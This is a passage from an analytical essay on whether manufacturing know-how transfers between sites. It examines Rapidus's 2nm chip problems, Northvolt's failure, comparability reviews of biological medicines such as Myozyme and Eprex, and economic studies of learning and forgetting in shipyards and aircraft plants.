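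The next step was apparently much harder. In November 2026, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company was having trouble combining its transistors into memory cells for SRAM, the fast memory built into a processor. *2奈米技術傳卡關 Rapidus量產恐延後 日本降低對台依賴遇阻*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, gave more detail from the underlying Bloomberg report, which relied on unnamed sources. Rapidus had needed working SRAM by the summer to stay on schedule and still didn't have it. It was also struggling to control dust and other particles in its clean room. The company said it still aimed to start mass production between October 2027 and March 2028, and declined to discuss technical details, citing confidentiality.

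A factory can make transistors that all switch properly and still be unable to make working memory from them, because a memory cell also depends on the transistors' relative strengths. An SRAM cell usually has six transistors. The ones that hold the stored bit must be strong enough to keep it while the chip reads it, but weak enough to be overwritten when the chip writes a new one.

The numbers are also unforgiving, because an advanced chip contains hundreds of millions of these cells. Suppose that 99.99% of transistors are good and that faults are independent. The share of good cells is then

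0.9999⁶ ≈ 0.9994

At that rate, a chip with 100 million cells would have about 60,000 bad ones. Designers include some spare cells, but not nearly enough to repair that many scattered faults. The working transistors of July 2025 were therefore weak evidence that Rapidus could make chips.

### What Rapidus was missing

Rapidus's trouble is easier than most to attribute to a lack of know-how. The company had $15 billion in state backing, and it had connected more than 200 pieces of equipment by June 2025, according to AEI's *Rapidus Achieves New Milestone With 2nm Prototype*. A lack of money or permits evidently hadn't stopped it from building the plant. It did have a problem with demand, which could ruin the business but can't make a memory cell fail. James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers but none that had committed to a large order.

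In its latest delay, in December 2026, Rapidus postponed mass production of some chips to the year ending March 2029 or later. The company said advances in AI had led potential customers to ask for more demanding specifications, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. Nikkei instead attributed the delay to technical bottlenecks, according to *追趕台積電遇瓶頸 Rapidus高效能AI晶片量產傳延至2028年* from the Taiwanese site 聯合新聞網. Both explanations could be true, since a process that can't yet make basic memory is even further from meeting tougher specifications, though Rapidus had an obvious reason to prefer the one about customer demand.

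It is less clear that IBM failed to pass on something it knew. Its laboratory needed only a few good devices, so IBM may never have learned how to make nearly all of them good. If so, Rapidus is developing a new process rather than copying a proven one. IBM may also have lacked the knowledge needed to prevent the particles. Experienced chipmakers have known for decades how to keep a clean room clean, but IBM no longer runs a factory and may be poorly placed to teach this.

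TSMC's experience suggests that established chipmakers kept their advantage at 2 nanometres, although Rapidus had hoped the new generation would narrow it. A Rapidus manager told the Government of Japan that 2-nanometre chips were so different from the previous generation that everyone would be starting from scratch. TSMC also had to adopt the new kind of transistor, but it already had years of practice with EUV and with finding the causes of bad yields. By the summer of 2026 it was reliably mass-producing 2-nanometre chips for Apple, according to the Nikkei report.

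Rapidus also chose to process every wafer individually, whereas established factories process wafers in batches for some steps, for example by putting dozens in an acid bath together. The company expects individual processing to produce more data for the AI models that will help tune the process. According to Koike's slides, a chip will take 50 days to make instead of the usual 120. At that rate, engineers who must see the result of one full trial before starting the next could complete seven trials a year rather than three, which would be very valuable to a firm with so much to learn. However, experience from conventional factories, including any its recruits brought, applies less well to the new line.

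### Northvolt's missing donor

Northvolt, founded by two former Tesla executives, was meant to give Europe its own battery industry. It built its main plant at Skellefteå in northern Sweden. Chinese and South Korean companies made much of the equipment and sent technicians to install it, and Northvolt recruited engineers with experience in Asia. But it had no working plant of its own to copy, and its suppliers knew more about building the machines than about running a whole factory.

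Northvolt's plant made its first battery cell at the end of 2021. In 2023, it produced less than 1% of its nominal capacity of 16 gigawatt-hours a year. In 2024, BMW cancelled a €2 billion order. Northvolt sought protection from its creditors in the United States that November and filed for bankruptcy in Sweden in March 2025.

Northvolt had large orders that it couldn't fill, so weak demand doesn't explain its low output in 2023. The plant didn't lack money at the start either, since Northvolt had raised billions. The money ran out partly because Northvolt still had to pay for the materials and wages that went into batteries it scrapped. Slowing sales of electric cars also made it harder to raise more.

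This makes a production failure very likely, but it doesn't show how much missing know-how contributed. Northvolt was also planning factories in other countries, developing its own materials and recycling old batteries, all of which took managers and engineers away from Skellefteå. An experienced Asian battery maker might have struggled with that many projects too. Comparing Skellefteå with a plant that had the same machines and an experienced operator would help show how much the missing know-how mattered.

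### The visiting technicians in Georgia

In September 2025, American immigration officers raided the site of a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia and detained several hundred South Korean workers. Many of them were there to install or adjust equipment, so the raid interrupted that work. President Trump suggested that the detained workers stay and train Americans.

The raid was close to an experiment because it removed the visiting staff but left the machines, drawings and money in place. However, it removed ordinary labour as well as know-how. If local electricians could have taken over after a week's briefing, the plant was mainly short of people. But if the work had to wait for particular technicians to return, they must have had know-how that the local workers lacked.

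Even that might not be tacit knowledge. Equipment makers often withhold their calibration software and service manuals, so a local engineer may be unable to adjust a machine because she doesn't have the password. The case also concerns installation, before the plant had any yield to compare with a donor plant's. It is good evidence that firms rely on visiting experts to start a factory, as TSMC did in Arizona, but weak evidence of how long the factory would need them.

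### China's controls on know-how

If a process moves abroad through experts, a government can hold it back by keeping them at home. China has long restricted exports of technology for processing rare earths, metals used in powerful magnets, and in December 2023 it banned exports of some technology for making the magnets. In July 2025, it began requiring licences to export certain technologies for refining lithium and making battery cathodes, which contain much of a battery's most expensive material. The controls cover know-how as well as goods, so a Chinese company may need permission to advise a foreign factory that it partly owns.

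Rules announced in October 2025 extended to technology for assembling, adjusting, maintaining and repairing rare-earth production lines, and restricted the help Chinese citizens could give to such projects abroad. China suspended these rules a month later during a trade truce with the United States.

The listed activities include adjustment and repair, which suggests that officials didn't think a factory's know-how was all in its drawings. They may have been wrong about how much foreigners would struggle without Chinese help, and the rules were also useful as a bargaining chip. The controls also don't distinguish between knowledge that can't be written down and knowledge a firm would rather not share, since they require a licence for both a service manual and an experienced technician.

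### Which transfers get reported

Journalists write more about failures than about routine successes, which makes transfers look riskier than they are. Northvolt's bankruptcy, for example, attracted more attention than any battery plant that opened on time. In a hypothetical set of 100 transfers, 80 succeed and 20 fail. If reporters investigate half of the failures but only one in twenty of the successes, readers will see ten failures and four successes, so the failure rate will appear to be 71% instead of 20%.

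Companies, by contrast, announce milestones and keep quiet about yields. Bloomberg's *Japan Inches Toward AI Goals With Rapidus' First Chip Prototype* (2025) noted that Koike didn't disclose how many of the chips worked when Rapidus unveiled its prototype in 2025. His slides a month later gave the first wafers' processing time as 12 days, 18 hours, 44 minutes and 32 seconds. But the graph of the transistors' performance had arbitrary units on both axes, so nobody outside the company could compare the transistors with IBM's. Most of the technical progress Rapidus announced after that concerned design kits for customers.

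Production figures are not much more help in judging yield. At the ceremony for TSMC's fifth Arizona plant, Apple's Tim Cook said he expected the site to make more than 100 million chips for Apple products in 2026, and AMD's Lisa Su said her company had shipped millions of processors made there. Trading Center explains that such counts can't even show which customer uses more of the plant's capacity, because the number of good chips on a wafer depends on the chips' size as well as the share that pass testing. A plant could reach either total with a mediocre yield if it started enough wafers. Big customers usually test chips from a new plant before they accept them, so Apple and AMD probably know how well Arizona matches Taiwan, but they have no reason to publish the results.

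## Regulatory records of biological medicines made at a new site or scale

A medicine maker that changes its production has to show a regulator that the product still matches what it made before. Regulators publish part of this evidence, whereas a chipmaker's customers can keep their test results private. The most useful files concern biological medicines, most of which are proteins made by living cells.

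The cells carry an added gene that fixes the order of the amino acids in the protein, but not the sugar chains that many proteins also carry. Enzymes inside the cell attach and trim these chains, and the result depends on the type of cell, its food and its health. The protein also has to fold into the right shape, and badly folded copies may clump into aggregates. Purification removes most of the cells' own proteins and DNA, but never all. Every batch is therefore a mixture of slightly different molecules, and a new cell line, vessel, feed or filter can change the mixture.

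Two medicines for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, show that the cells used to make a medicine can affect how patients respond to it. According to *Immunogenicity in Fabry Disease*, both contain an enzyme with the same amino acid sequence, but one is made in human cells and the other in hamster cells. The hamster-cell version carries a sugar that human tissue lacks and tends to provoke a stronger immune reaction.

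A bigger vessel changes the cells' surroundings even if every setting stays the same. Going from 160 litres to 2,000 multiplies the volume by 12.5. If the vessel keeps its shape, its height and width grow by a factor of about 2.3, the cube root of 12.5, so each litre has about 57% less surface through which to lose heat. Oxygen and food also take longer to spread, and engineers who stir harder to compensate may damage the cells. Manufacturers therefore cannot copy a process exactly into a vessel this much larger, whereas Intel could forbid its engineers to change anything because its new machines were the same size as the old ones.

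### "The process is the product"

Biotechnologists sum up this dependence as "the process is the product". Read strictly, this means that only the original process can make the medicine. A milder reading is that changing the process may alter the product in ways that routine tests miss, so the maker must control the process as well as test the finished product.

Regulators don't require a biological medicine made at a new site or scale to be identical to the original. Their common guideline is ICH Q5E, named after the international body that harmonizes rules on medicines. Under the American edition, FDA's *Q5E Comparability of Biotechnological/Biological Products Subject to Changes in Their Manufacturing Process* (2005), two products are comparable if they are "highly similar" and any differences have no adverse effect on safety or efficacy. If a change significantly improves the medicine,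 the two versions may not be comparable, though a regulator can still accept the new one.

The maker first works out what the change could affect and decides what will count as highly similar. It then tests product from before and after the change, often at several stages of production. EMEA (2007), the European regulator's guideline, follows the same order, with laboratory studies first and then animal or human studies if necessary. The maker needs no new trial if the laboratory results are convincing, but it should consider one if the tests are too crude or reveal a difference whose effect on patients nobody can predict.

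The tests that a maker runs before releasing each batch aren't enough for this purpose, because they check routine quality and leave much of the molecule unexamined. A batch can meet every specification and still differ in something important, as Fogbank's unusually clean feed did. FDA therefore recommends measuring the same property by methods that rely on different physical principles, and storing the product to see how it breaks down. Direct tests might all miss a trace of a protein-cutting enzyme, which would be noticed only after it had slowly broken down the medicine.

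Another mistake is to assume that two products match because no difference was found. BioMarin made Vimizim, an enzyme for a different inherited disease, at one site for its trials and at another for sale. Pink Sheet's *In Manufacturing, Absence Of Evidence Is Not Evidence Of Absence* reports that BioMarin found no statistically significant difference between the sites, and that the FDA, the American regulator, refused to accept this as evidence of comparability.

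A made-up example shows why the FDA was right. Suppose a maker tests five batches from each site, batch potency has a standard deviation of 5% at each site, and the new site's average is 4% lower. The 95% confidence interval then puts the new site's true average between about 11% lower and 3% higher. The difference isn't statistically significant, but the new product could be 11% weaker. To show a match, the maker should choose the largest tolerable difference in advance and then show that the whole interval lies within it. With a limit of 5%, that would take at least nine batches from each site, even if the two averages were equal.

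### Myozyme at 160, 2,000 and 4,000 litres

Pompe disease is an inherited lack of an enzyme that breaks down glycogen, a stored form of sugar. Glycogen builds up in the muscles, and most infants with the severe form die within a year. Myozyme, from the American firm Genzyme, replaces the enzyme. Its sugar chains help determine where in the body it goes. *Mannose-6-phosphate glycan for lysosomal targeting* explains that cells recognize a sugar called mannose-6-phosphate on such enzymes and take them in. Another sugar, sialic acid, helps keep the enzyme out of the liver.

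Genzyme ran its main trials with enzyme from 160-litre vessels, then moved to 2,000 litres to meet demand. The *Report on the Deliberation Results* (2007) by the Japanese regulator, PMDA, summarizes the comparison. Genzyme tested the enzyme's structure, its breakdown products and its uptake by patients' cells, and found no significant differences in quality. But a non-clinical study showed that the two versions moved through the body somewhat differently. Genzyme compared more batches and found that those with more sialic acid led to more enzyme in the blood over time. The sialic acid content of the 2,000-litre batches was within the old range but tended to be slightly lower.

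Scientists already knew that sialic acid affects how fast the body clears a protein, and Genzyme had a test for sialic acid. A superhuman modeller with the same measurements might have predicted the problem before the study, but would have found it harder to predict whether the problem would make a noticeable difference to patients. In mice, batches with different sialic acid levels reduced glycogen equally well. Japan's reviewers accepted the limits Genzyme proposed but advised the company to keep reviewing them.

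The FDA was stricter than European regulators, who had seen data on the 2,000-litre version and approved it. The FDA had approved the 160-litre product in April 2006, but two years later it classed the 2,000-litre version as a different product. Chemistry World's *Genzyme's Myozyme knocked back after scale-up* attributes the decision to differences in the sugar chains. By then, according to Genzyme (2008), 41 countries had approved the larger-scale version and about 900 patients were taking it. American patients under 18 stayed on the 160-litre product, according to *Myozyme 2000 L Supply Update* (2009) from AMDA, a patients' association.

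The regulators worked from the same guideline, so they probably disagreed about how much the difference mattered. An industry adviser told Chemistry World that outcomes can vary even within one agency, because each assessment depends on somebody's judgement of the data.

Genzyme had also run a trial of the 2,000-litre product in late-onset Pompe disease, with 60 patients on the drug and 30 on a placebo. Kammerman (2008) reviewed the trial for the FDA in *Statistical Comments BLA 125291*. In a six-minute walking test, the treated patients gained about 28 metres relative to the placebo group, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 54. The p-value was 0.035 by a standard method, but 0.06 by one better suited to the way the trial had assigned patients. The results for lung capacity were clearer.

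This trial could show that the 2,000-litre product worked, but not that it matched the older one, because nobody in the trial received the older one. A direct comparison would have been nearly impossible. The reported interval implies that patients' results had a standard deviation of about 59 metres, so Genzyme would have needed about 550 patients on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-metre difference. That is more patients in total than were taking the larger-scale product worldwide.

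The FDA held up approval again in November 2009, this time over deficiencies at Genzyme's Allston Landing plant, as Genzyme (2009) announced. The larger-scale product reached the American market in 2010 under a new name, Lumizyme. Its FDA label restricted it to patients aged eight and over with the late-onset form and no heart enlargement.

The restriction ended in August 2014. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Assessment report for paediatric studies submitted according to Article 46* (2015), the FDA decided that enzyme from 160-litre and 4,000-litre production was biochemically and clinically comparable. Genzyme then stopped a trial comparing the two in infants. The trial had enrolled four of a planned 24 patients, too few to show whether the two differed.

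BioCentury's *FDA approves Lumizyme for infantile Pompe's, says comparable to Myozyme* (2014) reports this finding alongside the 2008 decision. The earlier decision concerned the 2,000-litre material, so the finding did not simply reverse it. Genzyme may have learned to control the sugar chains better, or the FDA may have become less worried about them. Either way, a process 25 times larger than the original eventually made a comparable medicine, which counts against the strict reading of the slogan.

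### Asterisks in the public file

According to the published Japanese review, the most important change between the 160-litre and 2,000-litre cultures was that Genzyme added a substance to the early-stage culture. Asterisks replace the substance's name and concentration, along with temperatures, storage times and details of the filters. The review reports that sialic acid tended to fall slightly, but outside readers can't investigate whether the additive was responsible.

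Public regulatory records do contain some knowledge that manufacturers learned by experiment. The PMDA review reports that Genzyme found twice as much of this enzyme clumped at 4°C as at 8°C, even within the same batch. Without that test, an engineer would reasonably have stored it at 4°C, because proteins usually keep better when they are colder.

Even an unredacted file would leave out much of what a factory needs to know. Regulators care about the medicine that reaches patients, so a receiving site can show that its product is comparable even if it throws away half its batches. A firm that abandons a transfer before applying for approval may leave no public record. The files are therefore weak evidence of how much a receiving site had to relearn.

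### Eprex and the missing albumin

The Genzyme case began with a bigger vessel, whereas the maker of Eprex changed only the formulation, meaning the ingredients that accompany the active protein. Eprex is a brand of epoetin alfa, which stimulates the bone marrow to make red blood cells, and many of its users have kidney disease. It used to contain albumin from human blood as a stabilizer. *Anti-Erythropoietin Antibody Associated Pure Red Cell Aplasia Resolved after Liver Transplantation* reports that concerns about transmitting Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease led to a new formulation with glycine and the detergent polysorbate 80.

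Some patients then developed pure red cell aplasia. Their antibodies against the drug also neutralized the body's own version of the hormone, and their bone marrow almost stopped producing red cells. *Pure red cell aplasia and anti-erythropoietin antibodies in patients on hemodialysis* mentions only three reported cases in the first few years of this type of drug, and a peak in 2001. The rate reached 46.1 cases per 100,000 patient-years in 2001–2003.

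That is about one patient in 2,200 each year. If a trial had followed 1,000 patients for a year, there would have been a 63% chance of no cases. A 95% chance of at least one case would have required about 6,500 patients. The makers could therefore have run a large, careful trial of the new formulation and missed the problem.

Researchers have proposed two main explanations. The first is that the polysorbate drew compounds out of the rubber stoppers in prefilled syringes, and these provoked the immune system. The evidence is fairly specific, since *Antibody-mediated pure red cell aplasia related with epoetin-beta pegol (C.E.R.A.)* links the surge to syringes with uncoated stoppers. The surge ended after the maker switched to coated stoppers. But nearly all the patients at the peak had injected the drug under the skin, and injecting it that way was also barred for a time in kidney disease,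 so either change could have ended the surge.

The rival explanation is that the protein was less stable without albumin, so it clumped when syringes got warm, and the clumps provoked the antibodies. Some support comes from HX575, another firm's copy of Eprex. *Evaluation of the safety and immunogenicity of subcutaneous HX575 epoetin alfa* describes a trial that stopped early after two patients developed neutralizing antibodies. A few syringes from two batches contained unusually high levels of clumped protein. The likely cause was tungsten left by the hot metal pins the syringe maker used to shape the glass. According to *Extractables and Leachables in Pharmaceutical Products*, about one part per million of tungsten can be enough to make proteins clump.

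The HX575 case makes it more plausible that epoetin aggregates can cause antibodies, but it doesn't show that warm Eprex syringes contained aggregates. The stopper explanation has better direct evidence, though both mechanisms could have contributed. Under either explanation, nobody had fully recognized how albumin was protecting patients, so interviewing the production staff would probably have helped no more than in the Fogbank case.

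### The vaccine plant in Baltimore

Some failed transfers have much less to do with tacit knowledge. In 2020, Emergent BioSolutions agreed to make the active ingredients of Johnson & Johnson's and AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccines at its Baltimore plant. Both vaccines use a modified virus grown in human cells. In March 2021, it emerged that AstraZeneca's virus had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine large enough for up to 15 million doses.

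FDA inspectors who visited in April found poorly trained staff, dirty and damaged surfaces, and an inadequate investigation of the contamination. The government put Johnson & Johnson in charge of making its own vaccine at the plant and moved production of AstraZeneca's elsewhere. A congressional inquiry in 2022 concluded that the plant's failures had led to the loss of enough material for nearly 400 million doses.

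Vaccine makers have long known how to keep two viruses apart. They use separate rooms and equipment, control the movement of people and waste, and clean thoroughly. Regulators' manufacturing rules cover all of these precautions, so on the published evidence, Emergent mainly failed to do things that were already written down. Its staff may also have lacked the experience to notice trouble early, since the plant was expanding very quickly and had little practice with production on this scale. The FDA let production resume that summer under Johnson & Johnson's supervision, but this doesn't show whether a lack of know-how caused the failure, because the supervisors also brought authority and extra staff.

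Contamination also affects experienced manufacturers that haven't moved production. *Pegunigalsidase alfa* notes that a virus severely disrupted production of agalsidase beta, the hamster-cell medicine for Fabry disease, in 2009–2011. Genzyme had been selling the medicine for years. Counting every contaminated batch after a transfer as evidence of missing tacit knowledge would therefore exaggerate the problem.

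### Copying the medicine without its process

Biosimilars, which are close copies of biological medicines, are the best evidence against the strict reading of the slogan. Their makers work without the original manufacturer's cells, recipes or staff. They buy the medicine, measure it in detail, and adjust their own process until its product is close enough.

Biosimilar makers can buy many batches of the original medicine over several years, whereas the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had only three aircraft, which gave them a very rough idea of how much a part varied. With 30 batches, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation runs from about 0.8 to 1.3 times the measured value. A biosimilar maker can therefore estimate the original's variation fairly well and aim for the same range.

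The FDA has approved 82 biosimilars, according to The ASCO Post's *FDA Releases Updated Guidance on Biosimilar Development*. In October 2025, the agency proposed letting many makers skip trials that compare how well the copy and the original work, in a draft titled *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product* (2025). Makers would still have to study how the body absorbs and clears the copy and whether it provokes antibodies. The change is meant to save time and money, according to GaBI Online's *US guidance to remove biosimilar comparative efficacy studies* (2026). The draft was not final by March 2026, although the FDA had moved to withdraw its 2015 guidance on the subject.

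Latham & Watkins' *FDA Moves to Streamline Approach to Biosimilars* points out that the FDA had been reducing the need for such trials for years before the proposal, and that the draft formally covers only therapeutic proteins. The scientific argument for the proposal is strong. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's fast-evolving biosimilar and interchangeability frameworks* reports that the FDA thinks modern laboratory methods may detect relevant differences better than trials do. The walking test in Pompe disease supports this, since testing 90 patients could only place the result between 2 and 54 metres, while a chemist could measure a slight shift in sialic acid.

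A measured difference may also be harmless. Three firms sell an enzyme for Gaucher disease, another inherited disorder, and each makes it in a different type of cell. *Glycosylation and functionality of recombinant β-glucocerebrosidase from various production systems* found different sugar chains in the three products but similar activity, uptake by cells and distribution in the body. This evidence comes from the laboratory and from animals, so it can't rule out a difference in patients, but it suggests that a copy with slightly different sugar chains can still do the same job. *Analytical Characterization, Pharmacokinetics, Safety, and Preliminary Immunogenicity of GNR-062* describes a candidate copy of agalsidase beta with this kind of difference. Its total for one broad group of sugar chains is similar to the original's, but it has fewer of one type within that group.

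HX575 shows the limits of relying on measurement. Its maker matched the protein closely enough to win European approval for intravenous injection in 2007, but later had a problem with aggregates in a small number of syringes. If one syringe in 1,000 contains aggregates, an inspector who tests 20 has about a 2% chance of finding one. Close measurement works best when makers know which properties matter and the units in a batch are very similar.

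The strict reading of the slogan is therefore wrong for many proteins, since a different process can make a medicine that regulators and patients can treat as the same. Biosimilar makers still have to relearn how to make it, though. They can buy the original medicine and measure precisely what to aim for, but they have to choose their own cells and run many cultures to find out what raises or lowers each sugar on the protein.

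## Statistical studies of learning and forgetting in factories

A regulator's files can show whether a new site's medicine matched the old site's, but not how much work the match took. Economists can estimate this from a plant's output and the labour it used. Aircraft makers took an early interest in the relationship between output and labour. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) mentions a 1936 article on the cost of airplanes, which the economist Kenneth Arrow later cited in an influential paper on learning from production experience. On a typical learning curve, labour per unit falls steeply at first and then levels off as a plant makes more units.

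A plant that stops production may lose some of what it learned, a loss economists call organizational forgetting. Published estimates of this loss range from nearly everything within a year to nothing at all.

### The model

The standard learning curve is

c = a × K^(−b)

where c is the labour needed to make one unit and K is the plant's experience, counted in units of output. The constant *a* is the labour needed when K equals 1, and *b* measures how quickly labour falls as experience grows. Doubling K multiplies labour by 2^(−b). On an "80% learning curve", each doubling leaves labour at 80% of its previous level, so *b* is about 0.32. Lapré, in *Inside the Learning Curve*, notes that the curve becomes a straight line if both cost and output are plotted as logarithms.

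In the older version of the model, K is simply the number of units ever made, so a ship finished four years ago counts as much as one finished last month. To allow for forgetting, economists calculate K month by month:

K(t) = λ × K(t−1) + q(t−1)

Here K(t) is experience at the start of month t, q(t−1) is the previous month's output, and λ (lambda) is the share of experience that the plant keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the plant keeps all its experience and the equation reduces to the older model. If λ is 0.9, a ship finished a year ago counts as about 0.28 of a ship.

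Nobody can observe λ directly. A researcher picks a trial value, uses the production records to calculate K for every month, and sees how well the resulting curve predicts the labour actually used. She repeats this with other values and keeps the one that fits best. (In practice, software searches for *a*, *b* and λ together.)

Most of the information about λ comes from periods when output changed direction. While output grows smoothly, total experience and recent experience grow together, and almost any λ will fit. If output drops and labour per unit then rises, a λ below 1 fits better. But anything else that raises labour per unit when output is low, such as a firm keeping its staff on through a slump, will also look like forgetting in the model.

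The effect is also small from month to month. On an 80% curve, a plant with a λ of 0.96 needs only 1.3% more labour per unit after an idle month, and payroll records could easily be wrong by more than that.

### A year without output

Suppose a shipyard on an 80% curve has been building at a steady rate for a long time. If λ is below 1, its experience eventually stops growing, because it forgets as much each month as it learns. This happens when

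K = q / (1 − λ)

With a λ of 0.75, experience never exceeds four months' output. With a λ of 0.96, the ceiling is 25 months' output.

The yard then closes for a year. The share of its experience that remains is

0.75¹² ≈ 0.032, or 0.96¹² ≈ 0.61

and labour per ship is multiplied by

0.032^(−0.32) ≈ 3.0, or 0.61^(−0.32) ≈ 1.17

A ship that took 500,000 hours before the closure would take about 1.5 million hours at the lower λ and 585,000 at the higher one. The table also shows what happens if the yard goes straight back to its old monthly output.

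| Monthly λ | Experience left at restart | Extra labour per ship at restart | After 6 months' work | After 12 months' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3% | 204% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.96 | 61% | 17% | 12% | 9% |

The yard that forgets faster also recovers faster, because it never had more than four months' worth of experience to rebuild. The other yard loses much less but has still not fully recovered a year later. The calculation understates the harm of fast forgetting because it assumes the yard keeps up its old output, which would take three times the workforce if each ship took three times the labour. Even so, an expensive restart is a different problem from a slow one, and a single figure for λ is easy to misread.

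### Liberty ships

During the Second World War, American shipyards built more than 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo vessels with a largely standard design. Many yards built nearly the same ship at the same time, which allows a more controlled comparison than industrial history usually offers.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, fitted the forgetting model to data from several yards and concluded that experience depreciates rapidly. Their estimate of λ was about 0.75 a month, the lower value in the example above. At that rate, a yard would lose half its experience in less than two and a half months. Individual welders don't forget that fast, but a wartime yard might lose experience at that rate because trained workers were constantly leaving and the yard was hiring people who had never worked in one.

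The figure of 3% after a year is an extrapolation, however. The yards were working almost continuously, so the estimate depends on ordinary monthly changes in output, not on observations of a yard that closed for a year and reopened.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to primary sources in the National Archives and found much slower forgetting than earlier researchers had reported. He said that the true rate "may well be zero".

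Thompson's records allowed him to control for product mix, the different types of ship a yard was building. Some yards built Liberty variants, such as tankers, or moved on to other designs. A tanker took more hours to build because its design was different, and a researcher who counted it as an ordinary Liberty might attribute the increase in labour per ship to forgetting. Thompson also tried other forms of the learning curve and examined whether labour turnover was related to forgetting, though if the yards forgot almost nothing, turnover can have caused little forgetting.

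Thompson's estimate is more convincing than the earlier one because he had better data and removed an obvious source of error. But his estimate is consistent with some forgetting as well as with none, and the yards he studied were as busy as those in the other studies. The ship data are therefore good evidence against very fast forgetting in a working yard, but poor evidence about forgetting during a long closure.

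### Cranes and cracked hulls

The learning half of the model is also doubtful. In an earlier paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (1997) studied Calship, one of the largest yards in the programme. Output per worker there rose impressively, but much of the rise coincided with increases in capital per worker (equipment and facilities) and a fall in quality. He measured quality by the probability that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew.

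In a later version, Thompson reported that estimates of the learning rate were sensitive to whether he included the new data on capital. Some of the measured gain in productivity had come from lowering quality. A factory can make insulators faster by shipping them without checking for cracks, and this would appear as progress on a learning curve based only on labour.

If equipment produced some of the gains that economists credited to experience, a closure also raises labour by less than the worked example suggests. Suppose new equipment accounts for half the slope of an 80% curve. Experience alone then gives half the original *b*, which is an 89% curve. With a λ of 0.75, a year's closure would raise labour by about 74% instead of 204%, provided the equipment is still there and still works.

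Unmeasured capital can also distort the estimate of λ. If a yard installs cranes just before its output rises, labour per ship will be low in the same months that recent output is high. A researcher who doesn't know about the cranes will attribute too much of the labour saving to recent experience and conclude that older experience has faded.

The same problem affects a finding by Argote and colleagues that is more relevant to copied processes. They found some evidence that yards which began production later were more productive than those which began early. This suggests that knowledge passed between yards before production started, but the later yards may also have opened with better equipment, which would explain part of the difference. Once a yard was running, it didn't seem to benefit from what the others went on to learn. Intel's plants were similar before Copy Exactly, when each had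 to learn for itself.

### Airliners and missing parts

Lockheed's L-1011, a wide-bodied airliner, is a better case for studying forgetting because production slumped in the second half of the 1970s. Labour per aircraft rose, which the older model can't explain because it relies on cumulative output, which never falls. In a 2000 paper, the economist Lanier Benkard estimated from Lockheed's labour figures that the firm kept about 96% of its experience from one month to the next, or 61% over a year. He also found that experience with one version of the aircraft carried over only partly to another. A change of version could therefore raise labour per aircraft even if nobody had forgotten anything.

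In *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting* (2012), Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski argued that simpler explanations fit at least as well. Two of them had analysed the cost of a smaller airliner, the MD-80, at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what tended to go wrong on an assembly line.

According to Clement, the economists began with strikes at both companies. Supervisors and managers replaced the strikers on the line, so only the strikers fell out of practice. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then quickly returned to normal. The economists thought this was hard to reconcile with the large organizational forgetting that others had reported. The rise before a strike can't have been forgetting, because the workers hadn't left yet.

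But strikes are too short to settle the matter. On an 80% curve with a λ of 0.75, a complete two-month halt would noticeably raise labour per unit, by about 20%. With Benkard's 0.96, the rise would be less than 3%, and smaller still if managers kept some aircraft moving. A slight, brief increase in cost is therefore evidence against the first Liberty ship estimate but hardly any against Benkard's. The same is true of the simulations in *Do Industrial Relations Affect Plant Performance?* (Kleiner, Leonard and Pilarski, 2002), in which an aircraft maker returned to its earlier level of production within one to four months of strikes and slowdowns.

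Kleiner and colleagues' analysis of normal production is harder to dismiss. Their model of the assembly line included strikes, parts shortages and the number of in-service aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may ask the manufacturer to take a part it needs from an unfinished plane. The line must then wait for a replacement and fit the part again.

With these factors included, the model closely followed the actual cost of the MD-80, including a period when costs rose while output was increasing to meet new orders. A shortage of parts is a more natural explanation for that rise than forgetting, because suppliers often can't speed up as quickly as their customer, while higher output should add to a plant's experience.

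The evidence on the L-1011 itself is weaker. The economists had no data on Lockheed's parts shortages, so they used a substitute measure. Including it reduced the apparent role of forgetting but did not eliminate it. Shortages are also not a fully separate explanation, because forgetting at a supplier may cause them. A supplier that has made very few landing-gear legs for three years may deliver the next batch late because its own staff are out of practice. That forgetting would then appear in the model as a parts shortage.

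Benkard's 0.96 is therefore probably an underestimate of how much experience Lockheed itself retained. On an 80% curve, a plant with a monthly λ of 0.98 would still have 78% of its experience after an idle year and would need only 8% more labour per unit.

### The second shift

Epple, Argote and Devadas (1991), in *Organizational Learning Curves*, showed how comparing shifts can help locate a plant's knowledge. A new shift brings new people to the same machines. It should perform as well as the old shift from the start if everything the plant has learned is built into its technology, but should begin at the first crew's original level if the knowledge is all in that crew's heads.

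Epple, Argote and Murphy (1996), in *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer*, applied the idea to a plant that introduced a second shift. The learning curve gives an estimate of how much experience the new shift inherited, based on its performance. On an 80% curve, a shift that inherits a tenth of the first shift's experience needs about twice as much labour per unit as the first shift, while one that needs 5% more labour has inherited about 86% of that experience.

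The best-known result comes from a car assembly plant, where Levitt, List and Syverson used detailed production records to track defects per car (*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, 2013). When the second shift started, its defect rate was already near the level that the first shift had taken weeks to reach. The economists concluded that the workers played an important part in passing on the knowledge but hadn't retained most of it themselves.

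Workers can produce knowledge without having to retain it themselves. Suppose a worker notices that a door scratches the frame when she hangs it, and she tells her supervisor. An engineer then adds a rubber pad to the fixture that holds the door. The scratches stop, and they don't return when another worker takes over in the evening, even if nobody tells him about the pad. Levitt and colleagues say their finding fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity, which turned many small observations into lasting changes. They also looked at learning in the hundreds of separate processes along the line, since the plant as a whole improves only when enough of them do.

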